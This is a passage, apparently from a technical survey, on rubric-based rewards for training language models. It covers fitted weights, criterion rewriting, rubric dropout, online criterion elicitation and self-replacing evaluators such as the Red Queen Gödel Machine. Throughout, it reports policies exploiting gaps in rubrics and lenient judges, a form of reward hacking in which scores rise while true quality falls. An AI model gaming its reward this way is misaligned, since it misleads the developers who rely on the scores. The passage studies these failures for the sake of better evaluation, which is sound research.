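The root-mean-square error in predicted satisfaction was below 0.5 points, about half that of GPT-3.5's unadjusted rating. Adjusting the satisfaction rating without using the other eight answers helped, but Hashemi and colleagues say it "still works poorly", so the separate criteria added information. But a network has no list of weights for a doctor to inspect, and being able to inspect the weights was one of the main reasons for using a rubric.

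*SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum and fits its weights with the objective given earlier. The benchmark grades AI-written literature surveys in ten disciplines with different standards. For example, published physics surveys average 411 equations, while sociology reviews rely on narrative. *SurveyLens* therefore fits one set of weights each for the outline, content and references in every discipline, thirty sets in all.

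These weights are based on Gemini 3 Pro's choices between pairs of surveys, with each pair shown in both orders. The model stood in for experts. Thirty specialists with PhD-level training then checked the resulting rubric, so they could confirm or contradict the weights but did not set them. Google's Gemini Deep Research scored highest of the eleven systems, at 3.66 out of 5, but Gemini 3 Pro's own surveys came second to last, at 2.40, which is some evidence against a bias towards Gemini systems.

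A fit can also learn the judge's random errors. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) guards against this when scoring unfinished attempts by coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a rubric for each programming task, and a cheaper model scores every attempt from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The paper then fits weights to rank the attempts by their eventual test results, so the weights predict test outcomes instead of expert opinion.

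Before fitting, the program makes 200 noisy copies of the judge's scores. Each score has a 10 per cent chance of moving up a level and a 10 per cent chance of moving down a level. The search changes or swaps one weight at a time, keeps at most six criteria, and chooses the weights that do best on average across the copies. A weight that helps only because of one borderline verdict is usually not chosen.

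On 3,410 held-out pairs, agreement with the test results was 66.4 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's own weights and 72.9 per cent with the fitted weights. According to Yao and colleagues, the original weights were often higher for secondary behaviour than for the task's central difficulty, as in the fever rubric. Because they held out pairs rather than attempts, the same attempt can appear in both the fitting and held-out data. If the weights have already been fitted to pairs in which an attempt beats three failed ones, comparing it with a fourth is a weak test. The figures also compare only fitted and unfitted weights, so they don't show how much the added noise contributed.

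### Rewriting the criteria

No weight can repair a criterion that the judge misreads. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, therefore adjust the wording. They used ten short-answer exam questions with about 17,000 student responses that people had already scored. Their method improves the general instructions for writing a rubric, and each round goes as follows:

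1. A small Qwen model writes a rubric from the current instructions and uses it to score about 100 responses.
2. GPT-5.4 studies the disagreements with the human scores, groups them by cause and revises the instructions, without mentioning anything specific to the question.
3. The program accepts the revision only if agreement improves on separate validation responses.

The process stops after three rejections in a row, and most runs took three to seven rounds. The researchers ran it on every question from three starting points. In 27 of the 30 runs, the final instructions beat the initial ones on unseen responses. The median improvement in agreement over the experts' rubrics supplied with the data was 7.7 per cent.

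On four questions the experts' rubrics did worse than no rubric. One difference is negligible (0.689 against 0.690, where 1 is perfect agreement), and only one is large (0.317 against 0.397). Wang and colleagues don't claim that their rubrics are better in general. The experts wrote for human readers and used phrases such as "thoughtful and thorough", while the learned rubrics define each element and set exact boundaries, which suits a language-model judge. The method therefore fits the rubrics partly to the judge, and a developer who changes judges may need to repeat it.

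Fitting a rubric can also change what it measures. One question asked graders to assess how critical a student's stance was. The method started from instructions to identify key pieces of evidence and tightened the definitions each round. Responses that deserved 0 but received 1 fell from 51 to 9, while those that deserved 1 but received 0 rose from 11 to 82, and overall agreement dropped from 0.525 to 0.480. When the method started from a one-sentence instruction, which left it free to choose another approach, agreement on the same question rose from 0.348 to 0.598.

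In the paper that introduced AutoBenchmark, Li and colleagues at Meta use expert writing in place of expert ratings. They remove a section from a good scientific paper, have a model write a replacement, and assume that the original is better. Ordinary judging methods give the opposite result. Without a rubric, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 preferred the model's version in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. With a standard machine-written rubric, the model's version won every time.

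A second model then repeatedly rewrites the prompt that generates the rubrics, with instructions to widen the gap between the expert's score and the model's "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". On validation papers, the gap on the ten-point scale went from −4.2 to +2.76 by the fifth round. For continuations of stories by Nobel and Pulitzer winners, it started at +0.16 and peaked at +2.77 around the third round, so the last version of a prompt isn't necessarily the best. For Wikipedia articles, the peak was only +1.07.

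The early rubrics listed the facts a section should contain, so they rewarded sections that read like summaries of the whole paper. The later rubrics gave 35 to 40 per cent of the weight to keeping to the section's purpose and stopped penalising deliberate omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics had a bias towards content similar to that of the early rubrics.

Li and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the learned rubrics. In blind comparisons with the untrained model, the researchers themselves preferred the trained model's writing for 16 of 18 paper sections and 19 of 20 story continuations. The samples are small, but results this lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance.

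A rubric fitted this way could still be detecting human authorship more than good writing. To check, the researchers scored papers of low, medium and high quality, and the lead over GPT-5.6 grew with quality, from 0.37 to 0.95 to 1.39. That supports their interpretation, although another language model supplied the quality ratings.

### Replies that nobody judged

Fitted weights can fail on the replies an optimiser produces, because these differ from the replies the experts judged. For example, criterion F penalises recommending medicine without asking the baby's weight. If none of the judged replies makes this mistake, F never separates a preferred reply from the other one, so its weight has no effect on the first part of the fitting objective and the regulariser sets it to zero. The rubric loses this safeguard because the original model didn't need it, and training can then make this mistake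 more common without lowering the score.

The coding experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. The fitted rubrics agreed with the test results on 72.9 per cent of pairs at the time of fitting and 60.9 per cent during training. Yao and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the first comes from the attempts used to build the rubrics and the second from new attempts by a changing policy. A developer, though, needs the rubrics to judge those new attempts accurately.

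Training nevertheless raised the share of software problems that the policy solved from 44.5 to 51.6 per cent, slightly above the 49.7 per cent from training on the real test results. (The confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs, so the two methods may be equally good.) Training may have worked partly because unrelated errors cancel. Yao and colleagues show that averaging over B groups of attempts divides the typical size of such errors by √B, which is a factor of four for the 16 groups in each of their batches. Averaging doesn't shrink an error that pushes every group in the same direction, such as a missing penalty.

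Meta's researchers tracked the failure more closely because they fitted new rubrics after each round of training. The table gives the Qwen model's scores for paper sections, on a scale where the expert's own text scores 10.

| Rubrics fitted in | Before training | After training on first-round rubrics | After a second round of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 8.1 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| Second round | 10.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
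| Third round | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round of training, the model scored above the experts on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0. The researchers fitted the second set to expose the trained model's weaknesses, which partly explains the low score. But the untrained model scored higher on the same rubrics, so training must have introduced or worsened the faults they catch.

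The story model also began writing longer sentences during training, a change its rubric did not detect. Its sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 13 before training and 17 in the experts' continuations. Li and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a computed measure of how closely twelve features, such as sentence length and punctuation, matched the expert's text. Average sentence length fell to about 20 words, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

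### The written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design*, published in 2017 by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, takes this limit as its starting point. It treats a written objective as evidence about what the designer wanted, and as good evidence only for the situations the designer had in mind. The model assumes that

chance of writing an objective, given the true goal ∝ e^(β × how well the resulting behaviour serves the true goal in those situations)

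where β describes how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then works backwards from the objective to the goals that could have led someone to write it. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and has only maps with grass and dirt in mind. The robot later meets lava. Since the written reward is compatible with lava being harmless or disastrous, a cautious robot plans for the worse possibility and goes around.

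The same reasoning applies to the fever reply. The designer could have either of two goals. Under the first, only the content matters, and under the second, every 100 words beyond the first 100 also lowers the reply's value by 0.1. If she had only 100-word replies in mind, she would write the same rubric for either goal. Suppose the policy then produces a 600-word reply that scores 0.9 and a 100-word reply that scores 0.7. Under the second goal the long reply is worth only 0.4, so an optimiser that judges each reply by its lower value under the two goals picks the short one.

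This worked because the example named length as something that might matter. A grid map has a handful of terrain types, but nobody can list everything that could matter in a text, and almost every reply is unusual in some respect. An optimiser that avoided every unfamiliar feature would reject nearly all replies. The formula also requires knowing what behaviour each alternative rubric would have produced, which for a language model could mean a training run for each. And it assumes that designers choose an objective for the behaviour it leads to. A physician who writes grading criteria hasn't done that, and language models now write many rubrics without a designer who has particular situations in mind. A developer can still use the basic idea by keeping the replies that the experts saw and treating high scores for very different replies as unproven.

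### When the experts disagree

Hashemi and colleagues point out that reasonable judges can differ in what they like, how they combine those preferences into an overall verdict, and how they use the scale. A model with separate parameters for each judge can correct for differences in scale use, for example by learning that one annotator gives a 4 to almost everything. The other two differences aren't errors, and predicting ratings more accurately doesn't remove them.

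Suppose a perfectly fitted model predicts these ratings, from 1 to 4, for three fever replies:

| Reply | Doctor | Helpline adviser | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and detailed | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Short | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Medium | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The short reply ranks first by average rating, and the medium one ranks first by the lower of the two ratings. With three such doctors and one adviser on the panel, the long reply has the highest average, at 3.25. Whoever recruits the panel and chooses the rule therefore decides what the policy learns, even though every prediction is correct.

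Pooling everyone's comparisons makes this decision harder to see. If 60 of 100 experts prefer the more detailed of two replies, the best-fitting weight on detail, without a regulariser, is log(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.4. This weight accurately predicts that the detailed reply has a 60 per cent chance of winning. But an optimiser can raise the score by adding detail whenever the weight is positive, so unless something else in the score stops it, the resulting policy will follow the majority's preference every time.

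Developers also choose whose judgement to fit before they start fitting. Guo and colleagues allow for differences between disciplines but fit one standard within each. Meta's story rubrics reflect the taste of prize committees, and only for books old enough to be out of copyright. Modelling experts individually takes many ratings from each person, and the annotators in *LLM-Rubric* rated an average of about 31 conversations each. The data must also record who gave each verdict, because a pooled total doesn't show whether the 40 dissenters were careless or were all helpline advisers.

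## Changing the rubric while the system improves

A rubric can go out of date within one round of training, as it did in Li and colleagues' writing experiment. The same could happen to the fever rubric. Suppose that after a few hundred steps every reply tells the parent when to seek urgent care. Criterion A is still worth 4 points, but every reply in a GRPO group earns them, so A no longer affects any advantage. The policy can then raise its score only on the other criteria, perhaps by adding a third paragraph on thermometers, which the rubric doesn't penalise.

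Changing the rubric during training could fix both problems, but it makes scores hard to compare. If replies average 0.8 on one rubric and 0.6 on a longer one, the replies may have got worse or the new rubric may be harder. The system may also drift if it helps decide how its own work is scored. A loop that kept whichever rubric gave its replies the highest scores would soon reward little besides a friendly closing line.

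### Dropping criteria at random

The mildest method keeps the list and hides part of it. At each training step, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random share of the criteria from the reward:

reward = (m₁w₁c₁ + … + mₖwₖcₖ) ÷ (m₁w₁ + … + mₖwₖ)

Each m is 1 if its criterion counts at that step and 0 if it doesn't, and at least three criteria count at every step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria because GRPO compares their scores.

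If two of the five criteria are dropped when scoring the four fever replies from the training example, the result depends on which two. Without B and C, the reply that meets only A beats the reply that meets B to E by 4 points to 2. Without A and B, it loses 4 to 0. Averaged over all ten possible selections, the advantage of the reply that meets B to E falls from 1.34 to 0.44. That is still the highest of the four, so dropout weakens the push towards that reply but doesn't correct the ranking.

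Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies every response's average advantage by the same factor. It also adds noise, mostly for responses whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. They think this slows the learning of shortcuts that satisfy a single criterion, but they call this explanation an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

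They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science lists, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy on benchmarks outside the training data. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72. The table gives Claude's average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

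| Policy size and domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helps mainly by slowing the decline. By step 600, the 8-billion-parameter science policy had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were close, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout. But finding the peak takes a judge that costs 20 times as much per token. In the medical runs, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most, also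 did slightly worse than that baseline.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of randomly dropping criteria. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. A variant that drops similarly worded criteria together further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size.

Dropout can't supply a missing criterion, however. If the fever rubric doesn't mention length, neither does any selection from it.

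### Telling very good answers apart

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) changes the list itself, to make it better at ranking the best responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, justify this with a model of training under a KL penalty. Rank all of the original model's responses by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and suppose the rubric's scores are spread over the same range but sometimes in the wrong order. Training multiplies the probability of a response with score u by a factor proportional to e^(u/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The average quality afterwards is

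expected quality = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true rank of the response that scores u. The exponential makes mistakes near the top far more costly. At β = 0.2, reversing the order within the top tenth of responses costs 90 times as much quality as reversing it within the bottom tenth. As the penalty weakens, the policy concentrates on whatever scores highest. If the rubric reverses the order of the top 30 per cent, the policy ends up giving answers that are better than only 70 per cent of the original ones. A rubric that gets the top tenth right and ranks nothing else above it does nearly as well as a perfect one under moderate optimisation.

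In the model, the score depends on true quality alone, so equally good responses always score the same. This fails if the judge overrates a stock phrase, because a poor response containing the phrase can then get a top score. Preventing errors among the top scores then requires checking poor responses too.

To refine a rubric, a program scores a pool of responses from strong models and takes the top two. GPT-4.1 then describes how they differ and uses the differences to add or sharpen criteria. The process repeats with the new rubric. This happens before training, as it does when RubricArmor repairs a rubric, so the rubric doesn't adapt as the policy changes.

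Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each kind of rubric and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been through post-training. These are its win rates:

| Training | General prompts | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one pair from a stronger model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
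| Refined on four pairs from the stronger model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four pairs from several strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |

Better pairs helped in all three domains. On general and medical prompts, however, training with the initial rubrics did worse than fine-tuning on a strong model's answers. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that differences between the writer's and the judge's preferences wouldn't obscure the effect of refinement, but this makes the win rates less independent. HealthBench scores also rose, but by less, from 0.300 to 0.351.

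### Criteria from the policy's own responses

Answers from other models can't reveal a fault that only the policy develops. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds new criteria during training. At each step, the current policy and a control model each answer the prompt eight times. The control is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and writes a weighted criterion for any difference that the rubric doesn't cover. After duplicates are removed, about eight new criteria join the human-written list for that step only.

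In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives credit for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an unrequested remark about solubility in acid. The original rubric gives both full marks, but comparing them can produce a criterion that separates them.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum, but the rubric contains only some of the criteria. The error in the training update is then at most

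typical size of the policy's gradient × total weight of the missing criteria

Finding a missing criterion lowers this limit, but the result doesn't cover criteria that o3-mini gets wrong. If o3-mini prefers the longer fever reply because it is "thorough", the new criterion increases the error.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 3,400 prompts and reported gains of up to 8 per cent over training on the human-written rubrics alone. Scores on a changing rubric can't be compared over time, so the team measured progress on validation prompts whose rubrics never included the new criteria, and on public benchmarks such as GPQA, a multiple-choice science test.

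A list that keeps its new criteria also needs a way to remove them. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for agents that search for the answers to factual questions. A language model compares an agent's more and less accurate attempts at a question and proposes criteria for searching well. A criterion enters the pool only if its scores distinguish between attempts and correlate with the accuracy of the answers. The program removes it if it later fails either test. With Qwen3-8B, adding these criteria to the reward for a correct answer raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 56.9 to 61.1 per cent.

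Removing a criterion that every attempt meets is fairly safe here, because an agent that stops meeting it will get more answers wrong and lose reward. The fever rubric has no answer key, so if a designer removed A because every reply had met it, the policy could stop mentioning urgent care without losing reward. Keeping A would be safer, and it does no harm while every reply meets it.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

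*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets a search replace its whole evaluator. The name refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of agents that rewrite their own code. Each version in the archive contains a task agent (such as a paper writer), an evaluator (such as a paper reviewer) and a third agent that edits both. The program that runs the search and counts the scores stays fixed.

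The search proceeds in *epochs*:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator marks the work of every task agent.
2. The search meanwhile produces rival evaluators and tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of cases with human labels or objective results. For paper reviewers, it consists of papers with known accept-or-reject decisions.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it does better on the anchor. A tie leaves the old one in place.
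4. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents themselves and any results from ordinary tests.

To guard against luck, the comparison uses the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution as a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy. A reviewer that is right on 9 of 10 papers gets 0.64, and one that is right on 40 of 50 gets 0.69, so the second would rank higher.

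Erasing a retired evaluator's scores keeps the remaining scores comparable. When the researchers turned off erasure, the old scores stayed in the totals, and replacing an evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents. Re-scoring every old agent at once would take many evaluations, so the program re-scores an agent only when the search returns to it. The interval between possible replacements also doubles each time, which limits the total re-scoring to about twice the evaluation budget.

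The paper also limits how much a replacement can lose. Let Q be an evaluator's exact score on the anchor and η the largest error in any candidate's estimated score. Then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If all estimates are within 3 points, the new evaluator is at most 6 points worse than the old one. This worst case occurs when the program overestimates the new evaluator by 3 points and underestimates the old one by 3. Once every candidate has been scored on the whole anchor, the comparison is exact, so η is zero and every replacement is a gain. But Q describes only the cases in the anchor. If an evaluator is 84 per cent accurate on 100 labelled papers, that figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way as an estimate of its accuracy on similar papers. Choosing the best of many candidates also biases the estimate upwards.

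### Code and proofs

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the baseline search scored coding agents only by the benchmark's tests. The Red Queen search added a reviewer that read each agent's code changes. The best agent from this search passed 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, against 75.0 per cent for the baseline's best. The underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 68.8 per cent in a standard set-up at the same reasoning effort. There were only 28 held-out tasks, so the best agents from the two searches differ by two tasks, 23 against 21.

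Better reviewing probably doesn't explain the gain. The search had replaced its reviewer three times before it produced the winning coder, but these reviewers still accepted more than 80 per cent of the patches that failed the tests, so their decisions gave the search almost no information. The last reviewer, which came after the winning coder, accepted 21 per cent of failing patches but only 35 per cent of working ones. Iacob and colleagues point out that 83 per cent of the accepted code edits changed parts that affect both the coder and the reviewer, so work on the reviewer may have improved the coder directly. The difference could also be luck. On Polyglot, the Red Queen search led by three tasks out of 166 and used fewer tokens.

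For Olympiad proofs, the anchor was a set of human grades. The search turned a one-line grading instruction into a rubric that reserved 6 out of 7 points for nearly complete proofs and gave 1 point for substantial partial progress. A panel of three graders gave the best agent's proofs an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the baseline and 4.07 for a system designed by people for the task. Without the search's own grader on the panel, the averages were 4.03, 3.60 and 4.08, respectively.

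In a further experiment, the evaluator stayed the same and the task became harder. Agents designed rewards for training a four-legged robot to walk, with progressively wider obstacles in its path. On a held-out task, jumping, the average score was 19 per cent higher than when the walking task stayed the same. All five searches with the changing task produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five with the fixed task.

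### Papers and a lenient reviewer

Scientific papers can't be checked by running a test, so a panel of automated reviewers judged them instead. The writer agents received titles and abstracts and wrote 100 papers each, and the four reviewers on the panel accepted or rejected each submission.

| Reviewer | Writer from the baseline search | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 1% | 5% |
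| Reviewer from HyperAgents, an earlier system | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the baseline search | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen reviewer, after correction | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The Red Queen writer did better with every reviewer, so the improvement doesn't come only from scoring well with the reviewer that evolved alongside it. Finding the best writer took about five times as many tokens as finding the baseline's, but another writer from the same search reached 38.8 per cent with nearly the same number of tokens as the baseline's. It is harder to know whether the papers were any good, because one reviewer gave the same set 5 per cent and another gave it 86, and no human expert read them.

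The baseline search's reviewer was lenient towards machine-written papers, accepting 64 to 86 per cent of the writer agents' papers compared with 45 per cent of human papers. It was also the most accurate reviewer on the anchor's held-out papers, at 88 per cent. The leniency couldn't show up on the anchor because people wrote all of its papers.

Iacob and colleagues corrected for this with an *adversarial pool*. After a replacement, the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted went into the pool, and later reviewers earned credit for rejecting them:

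reviewer's score = ½ × share of good papers accepted + ¼ × share of weak papers rejected + ¼ × share of pool papers rejected

"Good" papers are those in the anchor that people had accepted, and "weak" papers are those they had rejected. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 per cent of human papers and 29 to 31 per cent of machine-written ones. But its accuracy on the human papers fell to 80 per cent, from 84 for the previous reviewer, and it accepted far fewer of them than people had, who accepted 50 per cent. Equal acceptance rates are also fair only if the two groups are equally good, which nobody checked. The formula gives credit for rejecting any paper in the pool, even one that deserved acceptance.

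There is still a good case for replacing reviewers. In a run with another model, Nemotron 3 Super, the reviewer stayed fixed, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its decisions no longer distinguished better papers from worse ones.

### Searching without a score

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) uses no evaluator during the search, which avoids the problem of choosing one. It gives a coding agent a copy of its own code and a record of its previous attempts to improve itself. The agent looks for what went wrong in those attempts, revises its code and passes the new version on. The agent can run its own checks, but it never sees a benchmark task or score. Two lines of agents develop side by side for ten generations and can read each other's records. One looks for missing abilities and the other for better ways to respond when a plan fails.

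The comparison below is between two searches guided by benchmark scores, one that always revises the latest version and one that picks parent versions from an archive. The figures are success rates on two sets of software repair tasks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, with models from two families.

| Agent | GPT-5.6, Verified | GPT-5.6, Multilingual | DeepSeek V4, Verified | DeepSeek V4, Multilingual |
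|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 76.4 | 53.3 | 81.8 | 68.3 |
| Guided search, latest version | 77.3 | 60.0 | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| Guided search, archive | 76.4 | 56.7 | 86.4 | 70.0 |
| SelfSearch, abilities | 78.2 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 66.7 |
| SelfSearch, adapting plans | 75.5 | 58.3 | 87.3 | 73.3 |

SelfSearch roughly matched the guided searches and cost less. With DeepSeek, it cost $4.03, against $7.90 and $8.59 for the others. Most of the differences in success are small, since one task is worth 0.9 points on Verified and 1.7 on Multilingual. The guided searches were also a weak baseline because they had only ten tasks to learn from. With more tasks they might do better, though at a higher cost.

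The method works partly because editing an agent is itself programming. One agent built a text-search tool because a record was too long to read in full, and later used the tool to find related tests while repairing software. A medical chatbot would not benefit in the same way, because editing its own code would teach it nothing about when a baby needs a doctor.

Yang and colleagues also used human judgement, refining the agents' instructions over several pilot searches by reading what the agents did. With DeepSeek on Multilingual, one of the two final versions beat the initial agent by 5 points and the other scored below it, so a developer still needs an evaluation to choose between them.

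### What checks the evaluator

Changing an evaluator safely requires outside evidence that the new one is better. In the Red Queen search, a reviewer scores the papers and is itself evaluated against the anchor, so there must also be evidence that the anchor's labels are correct and cover the cases that matter. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor confines them to the distinctions it already contains. If another model were added to check the anchor, that model would need to be checked too.

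For some tasks, the chain can end in a check that requires no judgement once people have agreed on it. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, and a program can count the points in a cap set. Software tests come close, but someone has to show that they cover what users need. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the project tests missed most changes in behaviour.

Human verdicts can end the chain only to the extent that people have reason to trust them. Experts disagree, as HealthBench's physicians did. Labels also become outdated because they cover only the work that existed when people gave them, as the leniency towards machine-written papers shows. A developer who changes evaluators repeatedly therefore needs new verdicts on current outputs from people who don't know the scores. The developer should also keep the old labelled cases to check whether a new evaluator has lost an ability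 that the old one had.

Real outcomes are often better evidence. For the fever chatbot, these might include whether parents of very ill babies sought care in time and whether parents of healthy babies avoided an unnecessary trip. These outcomes take time to observe and depend on many things besides the chatbot's reply, so a developer could use them to check a rubric every few months but not at every training step.

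Some tasks have none of these anchors. Experts may be unable to tell whether an answer is right, or may disagree about what a good one is, as the doctor and the helpline adviser did. In other cases the outcome comes too late to help. The experts in Goel and colleagues' study rated research plans that nobody had carried out. A developer could keep revising the rubric to match those ratings more closely, but still wouldn't know whether the plans would work.
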